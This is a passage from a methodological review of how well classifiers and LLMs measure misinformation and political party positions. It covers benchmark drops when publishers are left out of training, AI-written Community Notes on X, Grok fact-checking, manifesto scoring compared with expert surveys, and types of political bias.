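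Xiao and Mayer wanted to run three published classifiers on new material but could run only the Nasir network. Another of the three, TrollMagnifier, looks for Russian troll accounts on Reddit using six counts of how an account interacts with known trolls. Only one of the six, the number of comments on posts that trolls had also commented on, consistently gave an accuracy above 0.6 by itself. The data Xiao and Mayer received had no account names, so they couldn't check whether the accounts TrollMagnifier flagged looked like trolls.

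The third classifier, by Baly and colleagues, rates the factual reliability and political lean of 1,066 news websites from their articles, Wikipedia pages, social media accounts and web traffic. On 11 of 12 test sets, it did about as well with the text alone as with all the features. Xiao and Mayer could not test the classifier on current websites because the program that extracts the features was not available. Overall, fewer than 30% of their attempts to obtain a paper's code and data succeeded.

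The drop from 0.995 to about 0.50 therefore comes from one classifier. The review gives good evidence that most researchers never ran a test that could have revealed such a drop, but it doesn't show how large the drop would have been for other classifiers.

### Which changes hurt most

Verhoeven and colleagues measured the drop in performance separately for different kinds of change. Their benchmark contains 4.2 million English-language articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. Each article is labelled "reliable" or "unreliable" according to its publisher's rating by Media Bias/Fact Check. The researchers removed duplicates and hid publishers' references to themselves, to make it harder for a classifier to rely on shortcuts. They then fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a language model in the same family as BERT, on data that left out one kind of article, and tested it on that kind.

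They scored the model with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random labels and 1 for perfect ones and depends less than F1 on how common each category is. The table compares the score on articles like those in training with the score on the kind left out:

| Left out of training | Articles like those in training | Articles of the kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
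| One event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| "Questionable" publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Performance fell most when right-leaning publishers were left out of the training data. F1 dropped from 0.58 to 0.26 for unreliable articles and from 0.95 to 0.60 for reliable ones. Unreliable right-leaning publishers are far more common in the data than unreliable left-leaning ones, so leaving out the right also removed many of the unreliable examples. The model then learned mostly from centrist and left-leaning publishers and was tested on outlets with a different vocabulary and different concerns. The experiments on political bias address how each party's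 supporters are affected when platforms use such labels.

A new event, by contrast, did not reduce the model's performance. Its training data contained no articles about COVID-19, but the publishers apparently wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about everything else. Verhoeven and colleagues also suggest that the two kinds of unreliable publisher gave such different results because "questionable" sites imitate reliable news, so a model needs examples to spot them, while conspiracy sites write about subjects that mainstream outlets rarely cover.

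The drop in scores across years seems to come more from a change of publishers than from the passage of time, since the scores closely follow how many publishers two years have in common. Models trained on 2020, 2021 or 2022 scored between 0.45 and 0.47 on one another's years, while models trained on any year after 2017 scored only 0.26 to 0.34 on 2017.

In another experiment, the classifier still trained on hundreds of thousands of articles, but they came only from the most prolific publisher in each category. The gap between its scores on familiar and unfamiliar publishers widened from 0.10 to about 0.5. Many published datasets draw their reliable articles from a handful of outlets, so the scores reported on those datasets probably greatly overstate how well the classifiers would work on other outlets.

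Recognising individual publishers explains only part of the model's results. When the researchers trained the same model to name each article's publisher, it scored only 0.18 and succeeded mainly with the largest outlets. The original model must therefore also have learned features that similar publishers share.

The benchmark labels articles by publisher, which limits what it can show about falsehood. The researchers read 157 of the articles, drawn from every class of publisher, and judged that 30 were probably or almost certainly not credible. Of those 30, 26 came from publishers in the unreliable group, so the labels carry some information. But most of the articles looked acceptable when read alone, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can tell what sort of publisher wrote an article. Verhoeven and colleagues assume, plausibly but without testing it, that a change that hurts a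 model on this task would also hurt one that judges individual articles.

LLMs did not clearly solve the problem. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024 tested zero-shot, scored 0.25 on the benchmark. On a balanced subset of 28,000 articles, the fine-tuned model scored 0.41, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.46 and DeepSeek's reasoning model 0.52. Before answering, the two larger models wrote out reasoning that often mentioned the reputation of publishers and people quoted in the article. A human reader would use that knowledge too, but it helps less with a new outlet. The articles predate the models' training, so this experiment does not show how well the models would label articles published after it.

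### What Meta reported about its own mistakes

Companies that run classifiers on billions of posts could answer many of these questions, but they publish little. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave a rare figure in January 2025, when its head of global policy, Joel Kaplan, wrote that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. He wrote that automatic scanning for every kind of violation had caused too many mistakes. Meta kept automatic scanning for illegal content and severe violations, and began to rely more on users' reports for less severe ones. It also replaced its US programme of outside fact-checking with notes written by users. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) stated that the company had since halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of violating content had stayed low and largely unchanged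 in most problem areas.

Kaplan's figure corresponds to a precision of 80% to 90% but gives no information about recall. The later claim also doesn't show that the classifiers improved. If a system that removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, starts removing only 500 and is wrong just as often, its mistakes fall by half to 75 while its precision stays the same. Restricting what a classifier is allowed to do may be a sensible policy, but it is different from making the classifier more accurate.

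The figures also cover all kinds of violations, so nobody can work out the error rate for misinformation from them. Meta itself decided which removals were mistakes, and outsiders can't check those decisions because it doesn't publish the removed posts.

### AI-written notes on X

X, formerly Twitter, discloses far more about Community Notes, its system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and in practice it needs at least ten ratings. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring program.

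Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that propose Community Notes on X, though human raters still decide which ones appear. In the first months, a count in Columbia Journalism Review found eight AI accounts writing 5% to 10% of visible notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, put the AI share of helpful notes at 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January 2026. By June 2026, X's own program, Community Writer, alone produced 52% of helpful notes, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

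The Community Writer is a series of classifiers with a writing model in the middle. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at the company that runs X, describe what happened to the largest supply of candidate posts over 28 days in June:

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that at least one user had questioned | 682,889 |
| Kept by a model that predicts which posts will get a helpful note | 116,649 |
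| Writing models drafted a note | 76,787 |
| Other models approved the draft for submission | 8,981 |
| Human raters found a note helpful | 946 |

None of these stages labels a post true or false. The first model learned from past posts to predict whether a post would get a helpful note, using its text, likes and views, and its author's followers and history of notes. Posts with few views seldom collect ten ratings, so the model learned to drop them, even if they are false. This saves the volunteers' time but discards some posts that deserve a note. In the largest feed, this filtering reduced coverage of posts with successful human-written notes from 73.4% to 55.8%.

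The evidence on the quality of AI notes comes mostly from ratings. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write. Users had flagged every post it received, but it wrote no notes for about 29% of them because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and none for another 7% because it lacked evidence. It published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

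Li and Bakker's analysis of individual ratings found a small advantage for AI-written notes on X over human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters and about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. Among people who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the rest. Only 13% of the AI notes were rated helpful enough to appear, against 18% of the human ones, but X gave posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings against 51.

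A helpful rating doesn't show that a note is accurate. Raters may reward a neutral tone and familiar sources, and they rated the AI notes higher on both. The closest thing to a measure of accuracy is the "incorrect" tag, which raters could add to notes they found less than fully helpful. They used it about equally for AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%). They were much more likely to mark AI notes "not needed" (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the program had treated a joke, satire or an opinion as a factual claim.

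Researchers can't treat a post without a note as accurate either. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes without a verdict from raters had fewer than ten ratings. Notes have also tended to appear after roughly 80% of a post's engagement, according to earlier studies cited in *Needs More Ratings* (2026). The number of noted posts depends on what volunteers noticed and agreed about, which varies with topic, language and popularity as well as falsehood. The growth of AI-written notes also complicates comparisons over time. The daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, and much of that rise reflects a larger supply of notes, whether or not misinformation increased.

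### Users who ask Grok

Many people on X skip the notes and ask a chatbot, often by replying "@grok is this true?" to a post. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 such requests in English, sent between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI service with an account on X. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Most were about politics, economics and current events.

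On posts that both bots had rated, Grok and Perplexity agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases one rated the post true and the other false, and in the remaining third they differed less sharply. Renault and colleagues also had human fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts:

| | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok's replies and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's replies and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

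The last row is the standard for judging the others, since the fact-checkers disagreed about more than a third of the time. Both bots fell significantly short of that standard, though by less than ten points. Their rates are lower than many scores on known claims, but published verdicts can inflate those scores, and posts that puzzle ordinary users are more varied. With only 100 posts, the percentages could easily shift by several points in another sample.

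Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their rate of agreement was not significantly different from the rate among the fact-checkers themselves. Test results for a model therefore may not apply to every product built on it. The bot's answers can depend on its instructions, the version running that day and how it searches. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the bot gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions about the same AI-generated video, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025).

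Evidence from 2026 suggests that breaking news is still difficult for chatbots. *Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?*, a study presented at a conference in April, found that Grok was least accurate when misinformation first appeared and improved as experts commented. In February, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT on claims just before it published its own verdicts, so the models could not copy them. It found multiple errors, including answers that treated AI-generated political banners as real and a fake council poster as official. In ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), fact-checkers who reviewed Grok's replies during the 2026 war in Iran found failures on manipulated images and video, but also correct answers that cited professional fact-checks. These reviews focus on difficult cases, so they show what kinds of errors occur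 but not how often replies are wrong in general.

In two experiments with 705 American adults, He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had people check political headlines with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. Correct answers raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, but people's trust in the headlines also changed when the chatbot was wrong or reached no conclusion.

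Grok's results, good or bad, do not transfer directly to research coding. A user asks about one post in her own words, usually because she already doubts it, and the bot replies with a paragraph. The bot works without a codebook, and researchers must then convert its paragraph into a rating. A political scientist who labels 50,000 posts needs every post judged by the same written definition, with the same model version and the same access to evidence. She also needs labels for the many posts that nobody would think to question, which produce most false flags when misinformation is rare. The Grok study contains no such posts, so it cannot show how often a bot would wrongly flag them.

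## Party positions compared with expert surveys and coded manifestos

No record can establish how far left a party stands on taxes, so researchers who estimate party positions with LLMs compare the results with estimates by experts who know the party or by people who coded its manifesto. These two kinds of estimate often disagree, so a model's results can agree with one but not the other.

### Asking for scores and averaging them

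The usual method has four steps. The researcher first decides what the model will judge, which may be a sentence, a whole manifesto, a summary or only the party's name. She then defines a scale, such as 0 (extremely left-wing) to 100 (extremely right-wing), and tells the model to answer "NA" if the text does not address the issue. Next, she collects many scores, by asking about every sentence or asking several models, and averages them. Finally, she compares the averages with an outside measure of the same parties' positions.

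Estimating a party's position by averaging scores for small pieces of text predates LLMs. Wordscores averaged the scores of single words, and in 2016 Kenneth Benoit and colleagues averaged the ratings that paid online workers gave to manifesto sentences, a method called crowd coding. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, replaced the online workers with LLMs. They used the same 18 British manifestos and asked each model where every sentence stood on economic policy and on social policy, without naming the party. They compared the results with scores that political scientists had given the same sentences.

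The best models' averages correlated above 0.90 with the political scientists' (1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 that they are unrelated). The online workers had done about as well. A BERT model that Le Mens and Gallego fine-tuned on the workers' ratings did no better than the best LLMs, which were given no ratings.

With only three parties in the data, even a program that could only tell Labour from the Conservatives would get a fairly high correlation. Le Mens and Gallego therefore also calculated the correlation within each party, and it was still high for the best models. Adding a long description of left-wing and right-wing policies to the prompt made little difference, as with the codebook in the protest experiments.

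Le Mens and Gallego also tried giving the models a whole manifesto in one prompt. The results were similar for economic policy but worse for social policy and within parties. GPT-4 Turbo returned no social policy score for two of the manifestos. Le Mens and Gallego suspect that a model agrees best with human coders when it works through the text as the coders did. If so, some of the agreement above 0.90 comes from the shared procedure, and a model that read the manifestos in a different but equally sensible way might agree less with the coders.

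### Six issues in 21 languages

Some manifestos run to more than 150 pages and mention an issue in only a sentence or two. To deal with this, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, had language models summarise the manifestos before scoring. The study used 235 manifestos in 21 languages, all from years when an expert survey was also run. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote a short English summary of what each manifesto said on each of six issues.

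Each of the three models then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. The estimated position on each issue in each manifesto is the average of these 18 scores, or of fewer where a model answered "NA". Each point on the scale had a written description. On taxes, for example, 1 meant high public spending paid for by high taxes, 4 a balance, and 7 minimal spending and very low taxes. An earlier trial used an 11-point scale with descriptions only at the two ends, and its results were consistently worse.

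The table gives the correlation between the models' averages and the expert surveys, for the first run and for a second run three months later with updated versions of the same models. It also shows how well experts agree with each other, which Benoit and colleagues estimated by splitting the experts in one survey into two random halves 1,000 times and correlating the halves' averages:

| | Experts with experts | Models with experts, first run | Models with experts, second run |
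|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Social issues | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Immigration | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| European Union | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Environment | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Decentralisation | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

On four of the six issues, the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed among themselves. Benoit and colleagues treat agreement between experts as the most one could expect of a model. This benchmark slightly favors the models because it compares two halves of the expert panel, whose averages are noisier than a full panel's, so two full surveys would probably agree better. Even so, these are impressive results for manifestos in 21 languages.

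Three models whose weights anyone can download (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3) produced averages that correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with those of the commercial models on every issue except decentralisation. Researchers can archive a downloadable model and rerun it years later, which is not possible with a commercial model that its maker has withdrawn.

When the models scored the same manifestos twice, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90 across all issues. Trained people who applied the Manifesto Project's scheme in a 2012 experiment typically reached 0.3 to 0.5. This comparison favours the models because they had an easier task: they picked a number from 1 to 7, while the people chose among dozens of categories.

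Benoit and colleagues also scored the agreements that parties publish when they form a coalition government, which no expert survey covers. Most theories of coalitions predict that an agreement's position on an issue will fall between those of the member parties, because every member would gain by moving a position outside that range back into it. In 23 agreements, the models' estimates fitted this prediction 64% of the time, compared with 38% for estimates from hand-coded sentences. Hand coding did better only on decentralisation, with 61% against 43%. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on experts' opinions, although it does depend on the theory being right.

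### Positions that manifestos leave out

The models did worst on decentralisation, the question of whether power should move from national governments to regions and towns. Experts placed parties all along this scale, but nearly every manifesto favoured some decentralisation. The Manifesto Project's human coders also labelled very few sentences as favouring centralisation.

Benoit and colleagues conclude that the experts know things about the parties that the manifestos leave out. A party that opposes decentralization has little to gain by telling regional voters so. The pattern was similar but weaker on the environment, where experts placed some parties on the anti-environmental side although few manifestos took that position.

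The correlation is also low because the manifestos are so alike that small random differences in the scores determine how the parties rank. The models' second run on decentralisation correlated only 0.69 with their first, compared with at least 0.92 on every other issue, so their estimates were noisy as well as different from the experts'.

When a model and an expert survey disagree, which one is wrong depends on what the researcher wanted to measure. Manifestos are the right evidence for what parties promised, so an expert survey is a poor test of a model used for that purpose. If the researcher is studying what parties would do in office, a model can summarise the manifestos perfectly and still mislead her. She has to choose between these concepts before she picks a benchmark, because a low correlation doesn't show which one her study needs.

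The models also differed in how they handled issues that a manifesto did not mention. Claude's and Gemini's summaries tended to stop after noting the absence, which led to an "NA" score. GPT-4o's summaries often inferred a position from the manifesto's general ideology. Across all six issues, 21% of the scores based on Claude's summaries were missing, compared with 9% for GPT-4o's. On immigration, the figures were 42% and 24%. The summary prompt had no rule about inference, so the treatment of unmentioned issues varied by model. A researcher who wants only stated positions would need to add such a rule.

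### Right order, wrong level

A correlation shows whether two measures put the parties in a similar pattern. If a model added 0.8 to every party's score, or halved every score, its correlation with the experts would stay the same. A model can therefore correlate highly with the experts even if it scores every party too high or too close to the middle.

Corti and Siraj found the first of these errors in their panel of three models, which scored sentences from manifestos for the 2024 European Parliament election. The table compares the panel's averages with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey for the 25 parties that both covered. All differences are in points on the scale from 0 to 5:

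| | Environmental protection | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with experts | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Average difference from experts | 0.74 greener | 0.83 greener |
| Average size of the error, in either direction | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Parties within one standard deviation of the experts' average | 57% | 39% |

The panel put the parties in nearly the right order but scored them well over half a point too green. A researcher who counted every party above 3 as a supporter of climate policy would therefore count too many, because a party that the experts place at 2.3 would get about 3.1 from the panel. The error matters much less if she only wants to know whether greener parties win more votes in cities.

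Corti and Siraj think most of the difference reflects a gap between promises and behaviour, since parties write manifestos to win votes and experts also judge what parties do. But the three models were given the same sentences and still produced different scores. On environmental protection, Claude's scores were 0.48 points above the experts', and those of GPT-4o and Gemini were 0.87 points above. On climate change, the excess ranged from 0.51 to 1.12 points. A gap between promises and behaviour would affect all three models alike, so at least part of the excess must come from how the models scored the sentences or which ones they classified as relevant. The method may also add to the excess, because only relevant sentences count towards a position. A party with just two sentences on the environment, both favourable, can get a high score.

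The more the three models disagreed about a party, the further their estimates tended to be from the experts' scores, with rank correlations of 0.36 for environmental protection and 0.43 for climate change. These correlations are too weak to identify bad estimates reliably, partly because some disagreement came from sparse data. The models disagreed most about Die PARTEI, a German satirical party, but each had found only one or two relevant sentences in its manifesto.

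The second kind of error, scores too close to the middle, appeared in a test of older models. Caliskan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions*, had five models assign a Manifesto Project category to each of 140,432 text segments from 84 German, British and American manifestos. They calculated the project's standard left-right score, which is the percentage of segments in right-wing categories minus the percentage in left-wing ones. GPT-3.5's scores had the highest correlation with the human coders' scores, at 0.86, but placed both left-wing and right-wing parties nearer to the centre than the human coders did. A 10-point gap between two parties in GPT-3.5's scores corresponded to a gap of about 17 points in the human coders' scores.

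Caliskan and colleagues report that the models made manifestos look 73.64% less extreme than they were. That figure is the average amount by which their regression slopes exceed 1. A slope of 1.74 means that the models' differences between parties were roughly 58% as large as the human coders', so "about 42% less extreme" would be a better description, though that is still a large error.

They suggest that safety training and the mixture of views in the training data may push models towards moderate readings. Ordinary labelling mistakes could also make parties look more moderate. Suppose 45 of a manifesto's 100 sentences are right-wing, 15 are left-wing and the rest are neither, which gives a score of +30. If a model puts a third of both groups into neutral categories, it counts 30 right-wing sentences and 10 left-wing ones, and the score drops to +20. If the same happens to every manifesto,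 all the scores shrink by a third but still correlate perfectly with the original ones. The models in this test saw each sentence by itself, while the human coders could read the one before. Caliskan and colleagues found that the models often gave no category to sentences that needed context.

Corti and Siraj's newer models did not have this problem. The spread of their scores across parties was 1.01 times the experts' spread for environmental protection and 1.15 times for climate change. These models also scored positions directly instead of counting categories, so it isn't clear whether the improvement came from the newer models or the different method.

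### How much a party cares about an issue

Model estimates of salience agree less closely with expert surveys than their estimates of position do. For *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, Benoit and Laver, who also worked on the six-issue study, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how much weight each of 246 whole manifestos gave to the same six issues. The version that worked best required the model to divide a fixed total among the issues. Its salience estimates had an average correlation of 0.48 with expert surveys, whereas the correlations for positions had been around 0.90 on most issues. The salience correlations were much higher for the environment (0.71) and immigration (0.70) than for social policy (0.08).

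Other ways of asking did no better. Scoring each issue separately gave an average correlation of 0.43, ranking the issues gave 0.45, and comparing them two at a time gave only 0.27. Pairwise comparison probably did worse because it ignores the size of the difference between two issues, so weights of 0.20 and 0.19 give the same result as weights of 0.40 and 0.01.

It is hard to judge how important each issue is to a party, partly because parties state their positions openly but rarely say which issues matter least to them. A reader has to infer this from length, order and tone. The expert surveys also asked about something slightly different, because experts rated the importance of each issue without comparing it with the others and could call all six very important.

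The manifestos themselves also account for some of the disagreement over salience. Most contain long passages on the economy and social policy, whatever the party cares about most. The model gave these two issues more weight than the experts did, and so did the Manifesto Project's human coders. Corti and Siraj had similar trouble with salience. Their panel's scores had a rank correlation with the experts' of 0.45 for environmental protection but only 0.04 for climate change. On present evidence, researchers can use LLMs to estimate the positions in manifestos with some confidence, but they should treat salience estimates as measuring what the manifestos emphasise, not the parties' real priorities.

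### Recalling a party's reputation

A researcher can also ask the model about a party by name, without giving it any text. The model then relies on what its training data contained about the party, which is mostly what journalists, academics and voters have written. In *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 pairs of European party names and asked which party was further to the right. With 300 parties in a year, there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs.

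They turned the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from their match results. It gives each party a score and assumes that the probability of the model choosing party A over party B is

P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the two parties' scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the answers.

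Across nine European election years from 1979 to 2019, GPT-3.5's scores correlated 0.77 with expert surveys, 0.68 with where voters placed the parties, and 0.49 with the Manifesto Project's left-right scores. A model that reproduces parties' reputations would be expected to show this pattern, because experts and voters also judge parties partly by reputation. The lower correlation with the manifesto scores does not show that the model was wrong, since the expert surveys and manifesto scores also differed from each other, with a correlation of 0.44 for elections between 2005 and 2009 and 0.73 in 2019.

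Changes in GPT-3.5's scores for party positions from one election year to the next mostly had no detectable correlation with changes in any of the three benchmarks. Changes in the benchmarks correlated little better with each other, so this was a hard test. Still, a model's recollection is an unreliable source for whether a party moved to the right after losing an election.

GPT-3.5's confidence in its answers was not a useful measure of uncertainty. It assigned them an average probability of 99.97%, although many pairs must have contained parties with nearly the same position. Di Leo and colleagues got a more useful measure from the pattern of wins and losses across the pairwise comparisons, which gives wider margins of uncertainty for centrist parties.

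Recalled knowledge also seems to contain the order of parties without the distances between them. Attia and Chudziak asked seven models about the emphasis that eight Japanese and South Korean parties gave to a set of policy issues, supplying only the parties' names. In one version the model had to say which of a country's four parties stressed the issue most and which stressed it least. In the other it had to place a single party on a scale of four levels, from "not really addressed" to "a core priority". The answers came from the Manifesto Project's coding. The table compares the models with the fixed answer that would have scored highest:

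| | Models | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party on the exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

Neither of the two scores near 58% is informative without its baseline, which is the score from always giving the same answer. One is more than twice its baseline, and the other is far below its baseline.

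The models' placements were mostly too high. The models put the issue at one of the top two levels in 72.2% of their answers, but the coded manifestos supported such a placement in only 33.7% of cases. Attia and Chudziak think the training data explains this, because people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another but hardly ever write what percentage of a manifesto is about welfare. A model could learn the comparison from such text without learning the amount.

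The answer key defined the four levels by percentages, from less than 1% of the manifesto for the lowest to 10% or more for the highest, but the question described them only in words. A model could judge a party's priorities well and still choose the wrong level because it interpreted "a moderate focus" differently. Repeating the test with the percentages stated would show how much of the failure this explains.

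### Telling reading from recall

A model given a party's manifesto may still rely on what it learned about the party in training, particularly if the text names the party. This inflates its agreement with expert surveys and makes the method look more useful than it will be for new or obscure parties, about which the model learned little. Researchers can check for this in several ways.

The simplest way to test whether a model is relying on a party's reputation is to remove the party's name from the text. Benoit and colleagues removed party names and abbreviations from their summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated 0.99 with the old ones. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because fewer than half of the summaries had contained a name, so most were almost unchanged in the second test. The names were also still in the full manifestos that the models had summarized,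 so a party's reputation could have shaped its summary. Even without names, a manifesto's slogans, leader or best-known policy often reveal the party.

Corti and Siraj's panel is more exposed to this problem because they placed a line with the party's abbreviation, country and parliamentary group before each batch of sentences, though they told the models to ignore it. They plan to rerun the test without the line, which would show how much it affected the results. Experiments that change only the party's name on a text measure the name's effect more directly.

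The results for decentralisation give Benoit and colleagues a better argument. If the models had been reproducing expert opinion from their training data, their estimates should have matched the experts' on that issue too. Instead they agreed with the manifestos, which suggests that the models relied mostly on the text they were given. The researchers also argue that the expert survey data were not in the training data, but outsiders can't confirm this because the surveys are public and AI companies rarely disclose what they train on.

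Benoit and Laver tested Gemini on a topic that no manifesto was likely to mention, defending the Earth against asteroids. Gemini described the topic as very important when asked about it in a chat, but gave it a salience of zero every time it was included in the list of issues to judge from the manifestos. The model was therefore not adding its general opinion of what matters. It could still have used prior information about a particular party, which this test would not detect because no party is known for its views on asteroids.

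Supplying the facts tests whether a model instead understands the task but lacks the information. When Attia and Chudziak put the correct levels for all four parties in the prompt, the share of correct placements rose from 22.4% to 95.6%. The prompt contained the answer, as did the fact-checking summaries that ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so this result shows only that the models understood the question and could use the scale, not that they could work out the levels from a manifesto.

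Benoit and Laver recommend giving the model the text even where its answers without the text seem plausible, because other researchers can then check a score against a document. If a model rates a party as caring little about immigration without being given a text, nobody can find the sentence that led to the rating.

### Parties that no survey covers

The case for having models score parties from recall is strongest where parties have no manifestos, but the scores are also hardest to test there. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) used nine models to score 80 parties, mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, where many parties never publish a manifesto and expert surveys have little coverage. It treated each model as one expert on a panel and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 for agreement between them.

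As with human coders, high agreement between models does not make their scores right. The models learned from overlapping text, much of it probably from English-language media, so they may share mistaken impressions. Gara tested this on a small scale by having one model score the same parties again from cited documents. This changed the scores more than switching to a different model did. He calls the test an early pilot and says people who know the region still need to check the scores.

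The models in his panel also agreed more closely when given written definitions of the scales rather than only their names. Each model scored the parties once each way. With definitions, the average gap between two raters on a 21-point scale fell from 2.81 to 2.50, and their correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.89.

One disagreement remained under every definition. Different models gave opposite scores to parties that had helped to overthrow a government when asked how far those parties supported the foundations of the state. The models had the same facts, but some scored support for the old order, which the party had brought down, and others scored support for the new one, which it was defending. Gara regards the choice between the two as a political judgement that a sharper definition can't avoid. A researcher could at least state the choice openly and apply it to every party.

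### Placing a single post

A post on social media gives a model far less to work with than a manifesto. Le Mens and Gallego tested models on 899 tweets by members of the US Congress, all published after GPT-4's training data ended, so that the model could not have seen them. About 20 Americans rated each tweet from extremely left to extremely right without knowing who wrote it, and the average of their ratings served as the benchmark. The table shows each model's correlation with it, for all the tweets and for each party's tweets separately:

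| | All tweets | Democrats' tweets | Republicans' tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

A model can get a high correlation over all the tweets mainly by telling Democrats from Republicans. GPT-3.5 reached 0.76 overall but could hardly tell a moderate Democrat's tweet from a left-wing one. Studies of differences within a party, such as whether its candidates moved to the centre after a primary, should use the within-party figures.

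People also find it difficult to rate tweets consistently, especially within one party. Two randomly chosen people's ratings of the same tweets had a correlation of 0.55 across both parties, but only 0.20 for Democrats' tweets and 0.22 for Republicans'. The benchmark was much more reliable because it averaged the ratings of about 20 people. GPT-4o predicted one person's rating as well as the average of seven other people did. The human ratings cost £1,626 for 900 tweets, while the most expensive model cost about $1.50.

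The models did not all score the same tweets, because they could answer "NA" if a tweet had no political content. GPT-4o scored only 557 of the 899 tweets, while GPT-3.5 scored 840. GPT-4o mostly skipped tweets that many people had also declined to rate, so skipping them was reasonable. But its correlation covers the clearer tweets, so comparing the models' correlations directly would mean comparing them on different tweets.

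Averaging helps with tweets as it does with manifestos. Le Mens and Gallego scored 100 tweets from each of 98 senators and averaged each senator's scores. The best models' averages correlated above 0.90 with a standard measure of ideology derived from the senators' votes. This is stronger evidence than agreement with people who read the same tweets, because votes are behaviour and not text.

Some tests ask for a politician's party instead of a position, since party is a matter of record and avoids disputes over what counts as left-wing. In 2023 Petter Törnberg asked GPT-4 to guess from a single tweet whether the politician who wrote it was a Democrat or a Republican, and it did better than both experts and crowd workers. But guessing a party is a different task from placing a text on a left-right scale. A model can recognise a Democrat from a favourite topic or phrase in a tweet that takes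 no side, and a conservative Democrat's tweet may be to the right of a moderate Republican's.

A left-right score cannot replace stance detection, because two left-wing posts can disagree about the same policy. One may demand a carbon tax to cut emissions, while another rejects it because poor households would pay the most. A codebook for stance has to name the target and specify how to label a post that never mentions the tax but attacks the minister who proposed it.

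## Experiments on political bias in the labels

People who call a classifier politically biased can mean three things. The model may express political opinions when asked. It may label the same sentence differently when only the speaker's party changes, which researchers call a party-cue effect. Or it may make more mistakes on one party's texts than on another's, for example by flagging more of that party's accurate posts. Statisticians call this differential error.

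Most public argument about biased AI concerns the opinions that models express. Researchers often measure these with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that places the respondent on an economic scale and a social scale, each running from −10 to 10. Larger models tend to land on the left-libertarian side. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found that the placement depends heavily on how the test is run. They gave it to eight open models in 14 languages and hundreds of wordings, and changing only the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A program that always chose the first option would score 4.36 on the authoritarian side of the social scale.

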